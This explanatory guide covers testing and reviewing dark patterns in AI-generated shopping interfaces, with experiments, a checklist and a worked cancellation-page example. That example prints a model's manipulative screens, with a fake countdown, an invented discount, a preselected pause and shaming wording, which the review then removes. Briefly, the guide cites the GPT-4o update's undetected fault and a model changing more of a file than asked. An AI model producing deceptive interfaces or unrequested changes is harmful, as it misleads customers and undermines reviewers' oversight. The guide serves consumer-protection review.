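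Since July 2023, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has applied its Consumer Duty to financial products on sale to the public. The duty requires firms to communicate in a way that customers can understand and, where appropriate, to test important messages before sending them. It doesn't cover ordinary retailers such as shoe shops, but its approach would suit them too, because it concentrates on messages that lead to a decision.

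### Mild and aggressive versions of one offer

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz write that companies presumably use dark patterns because their own unpublished tests show that the designs are profitable. The two scholars set out to show that the same kind of test could identify the most manipulative designs.

Their first experiment had nearly 2,000 participants, chosen to resemble the US adult population. After a survey about privacy, participants were told that they had been signed up for a service protecting them against identity theft. It would be free for six months and then cost either $2.99 or $8.99 a month, unless they declined. The offer was fictitious, but participants didn't find out until later.

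The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who chose the second had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then give a reason. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people could not leave until a timer ran out, followed by a confusing question about whether they really wanted to decline.

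| Version | Accepted the service | Increase over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11.3% | – |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 points |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 points |

If the design didn't deter anyone who would otherwise have accepted, it caused about 56 percent of acceptances in the mild group and 73 percent in the aggressive group. The experiment can't show which people accepted because of the design. The price made almost no difference to acceptance.

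People with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than people with more. The aggressive version made participants angry, but the mild one more than doubled acceptance without a comparable backlash. A company that waits for complaints could therefore miss the mild version. Satisfaction scores might not reveal it either, much as users' approval didn't reveal the fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

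Each version combined several tricks, so Luguri and Strahilevitz ran a second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, to test each trick separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were the most effective. Loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well, while messages telling people to act now had no detectable effect.

That last result may not apply to a shop's countdown. An experiment by Koh and Seah found that countdowns and low-stock messages did increase purchases, especially among older consumers. People have little reason to rush to buy an identity protection plan, whereas a shopper who already wants a pair of shoes may worry about missing them.

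### What happens when people have to pay

The price mattered little in the first experiment in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (2025). Participants never had to enter a card number, and Zac, Huang and colleagues suspect that many didn't believe the service would cost anything, which would explain the result.

Zac and colleagues therefore added a payment page to their own experiment. They recruited 2,500 people in the UK to review the website of BeanStocks, a fictitious investment product, and analysed 2,252 complete responses. Once the review seemed to be over, a pop-up offered participants the chance to invest at least £10. The neutral pop-up had a green button for going to the payment page and a red one for rejecting the offer. Each of three other groups saw a single dark pattern:

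- **False hierarchy:** the same offer, with the "Reject" button in light grey.
- **Confirmshaming:** wording that made people feel bad about refusing.
- **Roach motel:** an offer that was easy to accept but harder to decline.

Anyone who accepted went to the same payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. False hierarchy had the strongest effect, raising both the number who first clicked and the number who committed to paying. The other two lost much of their effect on the payment page, and the result for roach motel was no longer statistically significant.

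A test should end where the real transaction does. If customers still have to pay on another page, a test that stops at the first click may overstate the harm. But if the shop already has their card details, the first click may complete the purchase.

Zac and colleagues found no sign that income or education changed people's susceptibility, whereas the earlier experiment found that education did. The two experiments differed in country, product and payment, so they don't show which finding would hold for a particular shop. There was some evidence that older people were more susceptible to false hierarchy and confirmshaming.

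The grey button's strong effect on BeanStocks also contrasts with its small effect on cookie choices, possibly because the BeanStocks buttons were a poor baseline. A red "Reject" button is conspicuous, so turning it grey is a large change. A different neutral page might have produced a smaller effect. Before seeing any results, a team should write down why it considers its baseline neutral.

Zac and colleagues also planned to test a trick question, but dropped it after session recordings showed a technical fault in the pop-up. Watching a few sessions before collecting the rest would catch such a fault earlier.

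### How many people a test needs

Suppose 10 percent of users accept an offer unintentionally on a neutral page, and a team wants to know whether a new page raises this to 15 percent. To measure unintentional acceptance, the team explains the offer plainly to everyone who accepted it and asks whether they meant to.

The number of people needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

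Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from p₁ to p₂. With rates of 0.10 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 people per version.

| Rise in unintentional acceptance | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% to 15% | about 680 |
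| 10% to 20% | about 200 |
| 10% to 25% | about 100 |

A test would need only about 110 people per version to detect an increase as large as the one from the mild version of the identity protection offer. It would need far more to detect the smaller increases that a busy shop might still care about.

A small team can start by removing the suspect element. If nobody can explain how a grey refusal button helps users, restyling it to match the other button is quicker than running a test.

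Otherwise, the team can check understanding on a single version. Someone should watch each participant use the page, then ask what they chose, what it costs and how they would get out of it. If one user in five misunderstands the page, a test with ten people has an 89 percent chance of including at least one who does. One clear misunderstanding can justify rewriting a sentence. But if all ten understand the page, the true rate of misunderstanding could still be as high as about 26 percent.

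With 50 people, the team can make a rough estimate. If 15 of them don't know that a free trial leads to a charge, the rate among all users is probably between 19 and 44 percent. That is too high, and the team can tell without testing a second version.

### Software agents in place of users

Recruiting people costs money, while software agents that operate websites are available at any hour. But agents can stand in for users only if the same designs work on them. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding dark patterns to 55 real websites as the pages loaded and writing 313 tasks, such as ordering a pizza, that led to those patterns.

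The researchers gave each of 29 people 10 to 20 of these tasks and ran five agents on the benchmark, all using models from 2025 or earlier. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 people said they had believed the dark patterns came from the websites themselves.

| Dark pattern | Avoided by people | Avoided by the five agents (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy | 100% | 95–100% |
| Forced action | 92% | 83–92% |
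| Fake social proof | 91% | 93–94% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 66–100% |
| Confirmshaming | 85% | 83–97% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60% | 45–84% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Preselection | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–15% |
| **Overall** | **67.5%** | **62.4–68.3%** |

People and agents had the most trouble with the same three patterns: trick wording, preselection and hidden information. Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people and agents overall, or between any two of them on a particular pattern. They conclude that agents can be a useful proxy for people like their participants, who were mostly young, well educated and regular online shoppers.

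This is weaker than evidence that people and agents behave alike. Judging from the percentages, people avoided preselection in 15 of 34 attempts, and the agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 4 of 30. That 31-point gap is large, though it wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People and agents can also have similar averages but fail on different pages, and a team that screens pages needs an agent that fails on the same pages as its users.

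An agent's results also depend on what it can see. Three of the agents received a page's underlying code as well as a screenshot, which probably helped them find faint close buttons that people and the other two agents missed. On some pages, however, the software marked a disguised button but not the small word "Advertisement" above it. The two agents that worked only from screenshots avoided disguised advertisements more often than the others. Neither type of agent had results closer to people's on every pattern.

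SusBench has no neutral versions for comparison, so its figures don't measure effect either. Its participants avoided false hierarchy every time, yet that was the most effective pattern in the BeanStocks experiment. SusBench participants had a task to complete and could dismiss whatever got in the way, whereas BeanStocks participants were deciding whether they wanted the product. SusBench also counts people as misled by hidden information if they never opened the text about an extra fee, although some may not have cared about the fee.

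The results support using agents to look for problems, but not to clear a page for release. If an agent ends up with a protection plan that its instructions didn't mention, someone should examine the page. But a person might still accept a plan that the agent declined. Guo and colleagues also caution that agents lack emotions, fatigue and changing attention, and recommend that teams check the agents' results against human data.

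As agents get better at avoiding dark patterns, they may become less useful as stand-ins for human users. Developers have good reason to train agents this way. An agent that never overlooks a preselected box would be an excellent shopping assistant, but a team would learn little from it about the customers who do.

### Harm that a short test misses

The BeanStocks experiment took about 15 to 20 minutes, and the identity protection offer would have been free for the first six months. A test that ends at sign-up can measure misunderstanding, but not whether people later notice the charge or manage to cancel. To learn that, a company has to follow real members after release and compare those who pay but never use the service with those who use it.

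Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a page raises unintentional acceptance from 10 to 30 percent among people with poor eyesight, who make up 5 percent of users, and affects nobody else. The overall rate rises only from 10 to 11 percent, and detecting that would take nearly 15,000 people per version. The test with 680 people per version would include about 34 from the affected group, too few to study reliably. Recruiting about 60 people with poor eyesight per version would be much more efficient, but the team can only do this if it has already thought of that group.

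### Exposing people to a suspect design

If a test shows that a design misleads people, it has misled some of its participants. Telling them about the trick beforehand would spoil the result, so researchers usually explain it afterwards. As soon as participants had responded to the offer, Zac and colleagues told them that the product didn't exist and that nobody would be charged. Guo and colleagues left out extreme shaming language, got an ethics board's approval for their plan and explained the dark patterns at the end. These precautions reduce the harm, but some people may still feel foolish for clicking.

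A sales test on live customers usually has none of these protections. The customers haven't agreed to take part, they spend real money, and nobody tells them later which version they saw. If a team suspects that a page hides a fee, it can ask a few recruited participants to use a copy that takes no payment, with someone present to explain the fee when they finish. It shouldn't show the page to thousands of shoppers to find out how many will pay.

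Testing on live customers is easier to defend when reviewers have found nothing wrong and two reasonable versions differ only slightly. Even then, the team should decide in advance what level of misunderstanding or cancellation will end the test, and should refund anyone who bought something by mistake, whichever version they saw.

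## A review procedure and checklist, with a worked example

A team can't run a user test on every generated screen, so it has to decide which screens need one and what to check on the others. A written checklist helps with both decisions. A team could start from the lists of dark patterns that regulators have published, though these are more useful for naming faults than for finding them.

### What the existing lists cover

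The longest list is in a September 2022 report by FTC staff. *FTC Renews Focus on Digital Dark Patterns* (2022), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, counts more than 30 practices in the report and its appendices. The European and Indian lists are shorter and closer to a checklist.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2022 on Deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023) include an annex with 16 patterns in six categories. Each entry has a definition, the articles of EU data protection law that the pattern may break, and references to examples in the main text. (For closing an account, the example numbers in the annex are one too low, so a reader looking for emotional pressure needs example 53 and not 52.)

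The *Guidelines for Prevention and Regulation of Dark Patterns, 2023* (2023), from India's Central Consumer Protection Authority, define 13 patterns and illustrate nearly all of them. They apply to platforms that offer goods or services in India, and to advertisers and sellers.

| Subject | EDPB annex | Indian guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| False deadlines, stock or demand | – | False urgency |
| Hidden charges and added items | – | Drip pricing, basket sneaking |
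| Invented reviews | – | Not named, though "false popularity" comes close |
| Unequal buttons | Hidden in plain sight | Interface interference |
| Guilt and fear | Emotional steering | Confirm shaming |
| Preselected options | Deceptive snugness | Only for paid extras |
| Difficult exit | Dead end, longer than necessary | Subscription trap |
| Repeated requests | Continuous prompting | Nagging |
| Unnecessary personal data | Continuous prompting | Forced action |

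The EDPB column has gaps because the EDPB annex is meant to protect personal data on social networks. A shop that used only this annex would find no questions about prices, stock or reviews.

The Indian list suits a shop better, but some of its definitions depend on intent. It defines a "trick question", for example, as the "deliberate" use of confusing language. A model can produce an unintended double negative, so a reviewer should look for confusing language whether or not it was deliberate. Other entries are stricter than many companies would expect. For example, requiring payment details for a free subscription counts as a subscription trap, which would cover an ordinary free trial that asks for a card.

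The EDPB covers account closure in much more detail than the Indian guidelines do. It accepts an expression of regret, but objects to a page that lists only the bad consequences of leaving. One confirmation step is reasonable because people click things by accident. The company should not require users to say why they are leaving, although it can ask afterwards. It may offer a pause instead, but may not preselect it. These rules concern data rights, but a shop could apply all of them to a paid membership.

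Neither the annex nor the Indian guidelines specify what a reviewer should open or click, what result is good enough, which records to keep, or who can stop a release.

### Whether checklists change what people do

Research on fairness in AI offers some evidence about how a checklist might work in a company. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a checklist for finding out whether an AI system might harm some groups of people more than others. The team designed it through interviews and workshops with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies.

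Participants said this work usually depended on a few individuals who cared about it. Raising a concern could make someone unpopular, and some worried about their careers. One participant described being an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no step for raising objections. Another wanted everyone to have a "big red button" they could press without becoming known as a troublemaker. A checklist could help by making objections an ordinary part of the job.

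Several participants also expected people to fill in a checklist without thinking. One recalled colleagues who had ticked every item on a security checklist and wrongly assumed that their software was safe. Another warned that teams could easily game any item with a numerical threshold. So the researchers left out thresholds and wrote items meant to make people discuss a problem.

The study recorded practitioners' hopes and fears but did not measure whether products became fairer. People who volunteer for a workshop on fairness may also be more enthusiastic about checklists than their colleagues.

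Madaio and colleagues review the use of checklists in aviation and medicine, where they have a longer history. Airline pilots sometimes skipped items that seemed redundant, or ran several together, and so missed critical actions. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. Some surgeons at first refused to use checklists. In one medical study, checklists were used more and worked better when the people who needed them had helped design them.

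A team should therefore expect to change any list it borrows, including the one below. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a later study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, points out that general-purpose resources can lack the relevance or detail people need to use them.

Thresholds are less of a problem for dark patterns than for fairness, because many of the faults are matters of fact, such as whether a newsletter box is ticked in advance. When a checklist question requires judgement, asking for evidence makes it harder to tick off the item carelessly, because a reviewer who has to attach the stock record, for example, must at least open it.

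### Fourteen questions

The checklist below combines the topics in the regulators' lists with the faults that researchers found in generated screens. "Rule" means a script can check the item, "person" means someone has to judge it, and "users" means only a test with users can answer it. Nobody has tested the list as a whole.

| Question | What to inspect | Pass condition | Evidence to keep | Checked by |
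|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is every claim true? | Prices, discounts, guarantees, sales figures and product facts | Each matches a current company record | The copy, with the record beside each claim | Person |
| 2. Are the reviews real? | Testimonials and star ratings | Each comes from an identifiable customer, and averages show the number of reviews | Review numbers and dates | Rule and person |
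| 3. Is the urgency real? | Deadlines, countdowns, stock and demand messages | The message follows the record, and earlier offers ended on time | Two timed screenshots and the record's history | Rule and person |
| 4. Is anything missing? | The facts that this type of screen must contain, such as price and renewal date | All appear before the button that commits the user | The list of required facts, marked on a screenshot | Person |
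| 5. Are the choices equally visible? | Size, contrast and position of the buttons for accepting and refusing | Same style, same screen | Style values from the code | Rule |
| 6. Is the wording fair? | Headings, button labels, and lists of gains and losses | Labels name the action, and the page gives both sides without guilt or fear | A note on each doubtful phrase | Person |
| 7. Do links and buttons match their labels? | Every link and button in the process | Each does what a first-time user would expect | A recording of the whole process | Person |
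| 8. Is leaving as easy as joining? | Screens, clicks and required answers in both directions | Leaving takes no more of any of them | Both recordings, with the counts | Rule |
| 9. Can people undo a step? | Close, back and remove buttons | Each works, and people keep what they had entered | The test log | Rule |
| 10. Are optional extras off? | Boxes, options and the cart in a fresh session | Nothing optional is selected or added | The state of the page before the first click | Rule |
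| 11. Is all the data necessary? | Every field in the form | Each has an approved purpose, which the form explains | A list of fields and purposes | Person |
| 12. Does "no" last? | The same request on later screens and visits | It does not return within a period the team has set | Prompts shown to a test account over 30 days | Rule |
| 13. Do people understand their choice? | What users say straight after choosing | Misunderstanding stays below a limit set in advance | Questions and answers | Users |
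| 14. Do people stand by their choice? | Choices that users reverse after a plain explanation | No more reversals than on a neutral page | Results for both pages | Users |

Five questions need only a script, five need only a person and two need both. The last two need users.

A bad design can meet some of the pass conditions. A cancellation page could pass question 8 by putting 900 words on one screen, so someone also has to read it. Question 4 needs a separate list of required facts for each type of screen. The form should require a reason for each "not applicable" answer. Otherwise a busy reviewer can skip items, as the pilots did.

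For the judgement questions, reviewers can borrow a method from Sun and colleagues, whose human annotators asked whether each possible dark pattern violates what a user could reasonably expect and, if so, exactly how it gets in the user's way. Their example is a privacy policy that says users can make requests "via email or webform" but gives no email address, and whose only working form is behind a link labelled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". Someone who wants a copy of their data would not expect to click that. The contradiction between the policy and the page and the misleading link are separate faults and need separate repairs.

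Asking both questions also keeps reviewers from objecting to every extra click. An identity check before someone downloads their personal data is a nuisance, but most people would expect it.

### The order of work

The team should first sort its screens by risk. The sorting below is based partly on the rates for each type of screen in Chen and colleagues' audit, and partly on how much a fault could harm the user.

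| Risk | Typical screens | Review |
|---|---|---|
| High | Sign-up, payment, consent, cancellation, sales banners | All 14 questions and two reviewers, with user tests for new designs |
| Medium | Product pages, ratings, shopping carts | Questions 1 to 12 and one reviewer |
| Low | Search panels, order tracking | The scripts, and a person for one screen in ten |

A screen should move up when its contents change. An order-tracking page that gains an offer for a paid membership is no longer low-risk.

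Suppose a team produces 100 screens a month, of which 15 are high-risk, 35 medium and 50 low. If each reviewer needs 30 minutes for a high-risk screen and 10 minutes for any other, the review takes about 22 hours a month, not counting user tests. If two reviewers each spent 30 minutes on every screen, it would take 100 hours.

The scripts run first because they are quick and the faults they find are rarely debatable. There is no point in asking two people to read a page that will be sent back anyway for a pre-ticked box.

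Next, someone goes through the whole process as a customer would, starting where a customer would look for it. The annotators in the data-broker study recorded the screen throughout, saved a screenshot of each page and described aloud what they noticed. A team can do the same with ordinary recording software. An approved screen may still be part of a bad process, for example if the cancellation page is fair but the link to it leads to a help article instead.

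Two reviewers then examine each high-risk screen separately and write down their answers before discussing them. At least one should have had no part in making the screen. The EDPB recommends teams that include designers, data protection officers and decision-makers. For a cancellation page, a designer and a customer-support worker would be a good pair, since support workers hear from people who couldn't find how to cancel.

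Either reviewer can put the release on hold. The team should name one person who can lift a hold, such as the head of customer support, and a deputy for when that person is away. The person who wrote the prompt and the manager whose sales target depends on the page should not fill either role. Whoever decides must give a written reason for lifting a hold or for refusing to lift one after a repair.

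Putting a "hold" box next to "release" on the form for every screen helps make holds routine, so reviewers need no special courage to use it. The team can also count its holds. If reviewers have examined 60 high-risk screens without holding any, either the prompts have become very good or reviewers are reluctant to object. The team can find out which by planting a few known faults and checking whether reviewers hold those screens.

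**Approval applies to one version of a screen.** A model asked to "make the heading friendlier" may rewrite the whole file, and could also change a button or drop a sentence about renewal. When a reviewer approves a screen, the release software can store a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anything in the file does. The software can then block any version with a different fingerprint from being published.

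After each regeneration, all the scripts run again, which takes almost no effort. A reviewer compares the old and new versions and reads every changed sentence. For a high-risk screen, someone also repeats the whole process. If the only change is a corrected typo, the comparison will take a minute.

### A membership-cancellation page

The shop, page, reviewers and results in this example are all invented, but the faults resemble ones that researchers and regulators have described.

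The shop charges $8 a month for membership. A member who has paid until 30 June wants to leave and has 1,200 reward points, worth $12. Under the shop's terms, points remain valid for 90 days after a membership ends. An employee gives the model this prompt:

> Create the page where members of our online shop cancel their membership. Reduce cancellations. Remind members of their benefits: free delivery, member prices and reward points. Keep the tone warm.

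The model returns two screens. The first contains the following text:

> **Wait! Don't lose everything**
>
> We're sad to see you go. If you cancel today, you will immediately lose free delivery, member prices and your 1,200 points. Most members who leave come back within a month.
>
> Why are you leaving? (required)
>
> ● Pause my membership (recommended)
> ○ Cancel my membership
>
> **KEEP MY BENEFITS** (large green button)
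> Continue (small grey button)

A member who selects "Cancel my membership" and clicks "Continue" sees the second screen:

> **Last chance: 20% off for three months!**
>
> Offer ends in 10:00
>
> **CLAIM MY DISCOUNT** (large green button)
> No thanks, I'd rather pay full price (grey text)

The shop treats cancellation pages as high-risk, so the page goes through every check.

| Check | Faults |
|---|---|
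| Scripts | The pause option is preselected. The buttons are unequal. The countdown returns to 10:00 when the page reloads. Leaving takes two screens and a required answer, while joining takes one screen and no explanation. |
| Company records | Benefits last until 30 June, and points for 90 days after that. No figures support the sentence about members who come back. The shop has no 20 percent discount. |
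| Whole process | The link to the page reads "Manage benefits". The back button on the second screen leads to the account page, so the member has to start again. |
| First reviewer | The heading exaggerates. The refusal on the second screen shames the member. The page never mentions the $8 a month that the member would save. |
| Second reviewer | The heading exaggerates. The page does not give the date on which membership ends. |

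The scripts' results alone were enough to send the page back, but for this example the shop continued the review so that the table would show what each check adds. The two reviewers agreed about the heading, but each found an omission the other had missed.

Neither regulator's list covers every problem here. The EDPB's examples include a preselected pause, a compulsory reason for leaving and the warning "you'll lose everything forever", which is almost this page's heading. But the annex has no entry for a fake countdown or an invented discount. The Indian list covers the countdown, the shaming and the lengthy exit, but mentions preselection only for paid extras.

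The head of customer support, who decides on holds, removes the second screen altogether. The shop could have made the discount real, but an extra screen would still have made leaving harder than joining. The line about being sad goes too. The employee then rewrites the prompt to ask for a page that helps members leave or stay with a clear view of the costs, and supplies the dates and prices. After some editing, the new page reads:

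> **Cancel your membership**
>
> You pay $8 a month. If you cancel now, you won't pay again, and your benefits will continue until 30 June.
>
> From 1 July, you will pay the standard prices and delivery charges. You can spend your 1,200 points ($12) until 28 September.
>
> **Cancel membership**
> **Keep membership**
>
> You can also pause for up to three months.

The two buttons have the same size and colours. The link on the account page now reads "Cancel membership". Clicking the cancel button completes the cancellation and opens a confirmation that repeats the end date and lets the member give a reason if they want to.

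Ten recruited people then try a copy of the page. All of them know what they will pay next month, but two think cancelling will also delete their account and past orders. The shop adds "Your account and past orders will stay" before the buttons, then reruns the scripts and the reviewers' comparison because the file has changed.

**The reviewers disagree about the pause.** The first wants to keep it because a member who is going abroad for the summer may not want to cancel and rejoin. The second wants to remove it because the member has asked to leave, and someone who pauses may forget and start paying again in October. Both have a point. Under EDPB guidance, a pause can be useful as long as the company doesn't impose it. In the Chen audit, however, the most extreme cancellation screens offered a pause but no way to cancel.

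The head of customer support keeps the pause option on two conditions. The shop must email the member a week before payments restart, with a link that cancels in one click, and the page must state the date of the next payment before anyone confirms a pause. The recorded reasons are that the option adds no step for people who want to leave and that the email deals with the most likely harm. The record also includes the second reviewer's objection. If more than one in ten people who pause ask for a refund of the next payment, the shop will move the option to a different page.

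Another company could reasonably have removed the pause. The written decision lets a later reviewer see what the shop knew and includes a figure that would show the decision was wrong.

### Interfaces generated separately for each user

Everyone saw the same text on the cancellation page. Some software now uses a model to generate a screen while the user waits, so members see different pages that nobody can read beforehand. The team can still review the parts in advance, restrict how the model combines them and check what users received.

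The first restriction is to use only **approved components**. Developers build and review a fixed set of buttons, forms and panels, and the model can only choose among them. Google released A2UI, an open format that works this way, in December 2025. The model sends a description of the screen, and the app draws it with components from a catalogue that the app's developer controls. If the catalogue's only component for accepting or refusing has two equal buttons, the model cannot make one of them small and grey.

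A catalogue doesn't make the text true, and a well-designed panel can still display a false claim such as "Only 2 left". For text that affects a decision, the shop can write sentences in advance with gaps for data, such as "Your benefits will continue until [end date]", and have its own software fill the gaps from the member's record. The model chooses which sentences to show, and the shop marks some of them as compulsory. Free text from the model belongs where a mistake would do little harm, such as in a greeting or a summary of recent orders.

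Components that are fair on their own can also pressure users when combined. Five offers in a row before the exit are an obstacle, even though one offer on a page is ordinary marketing. The software that renders the page can enforce limits, such as one offer per page and no offer that the user has already refused. If a generated page breaks a limit or lacks a required sentence, the software shows a standard page that people have reviewed instead.

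Cancellation, consent and payment pages gain little from varying between users, so a team can reasonably keep them fixed and generate only the screens around them.

After release, people need to read a sample of the pages that users saw. This works only if the software stores each page as it appeared, with the model version and its input data, since regenerating the page may give a different result. The sample has to be fairly large to find rare faults. If one page in 1,000 contains a serious fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 26 percent chance of including a faulty page, and the team would need about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. People could instead examine the pages that a detector flags and a smaller random sample of the rest.

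Monitoring can reveal harm that reviewers missed on the page. Useful figures include refunds, complaints, and the share of people who start to cancel but don't finish. The team should compare these figures between groups of users, because a model that adapts its pages might put more pressure on older members or on people who have given in before. The team should also keep a small group on the standard page for comparison. If 12 percent of members with generated pages abandon a cancellation, compared with 5 percent on the standard page, somebody should read the generated pages that week.

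Someone also needs the authority to switch every user back to the standard page without waiting for a meeting. Before turning on the generated pages, the team should set the thresholds that trigger this switch and practise it at least once. A change of model, catalogue or instructions counts as a new release, even if nobody has edited a screen. Before that release goes live, the team can generate several hundred pages for invented users with varied histories and check them against the same 14 questions.
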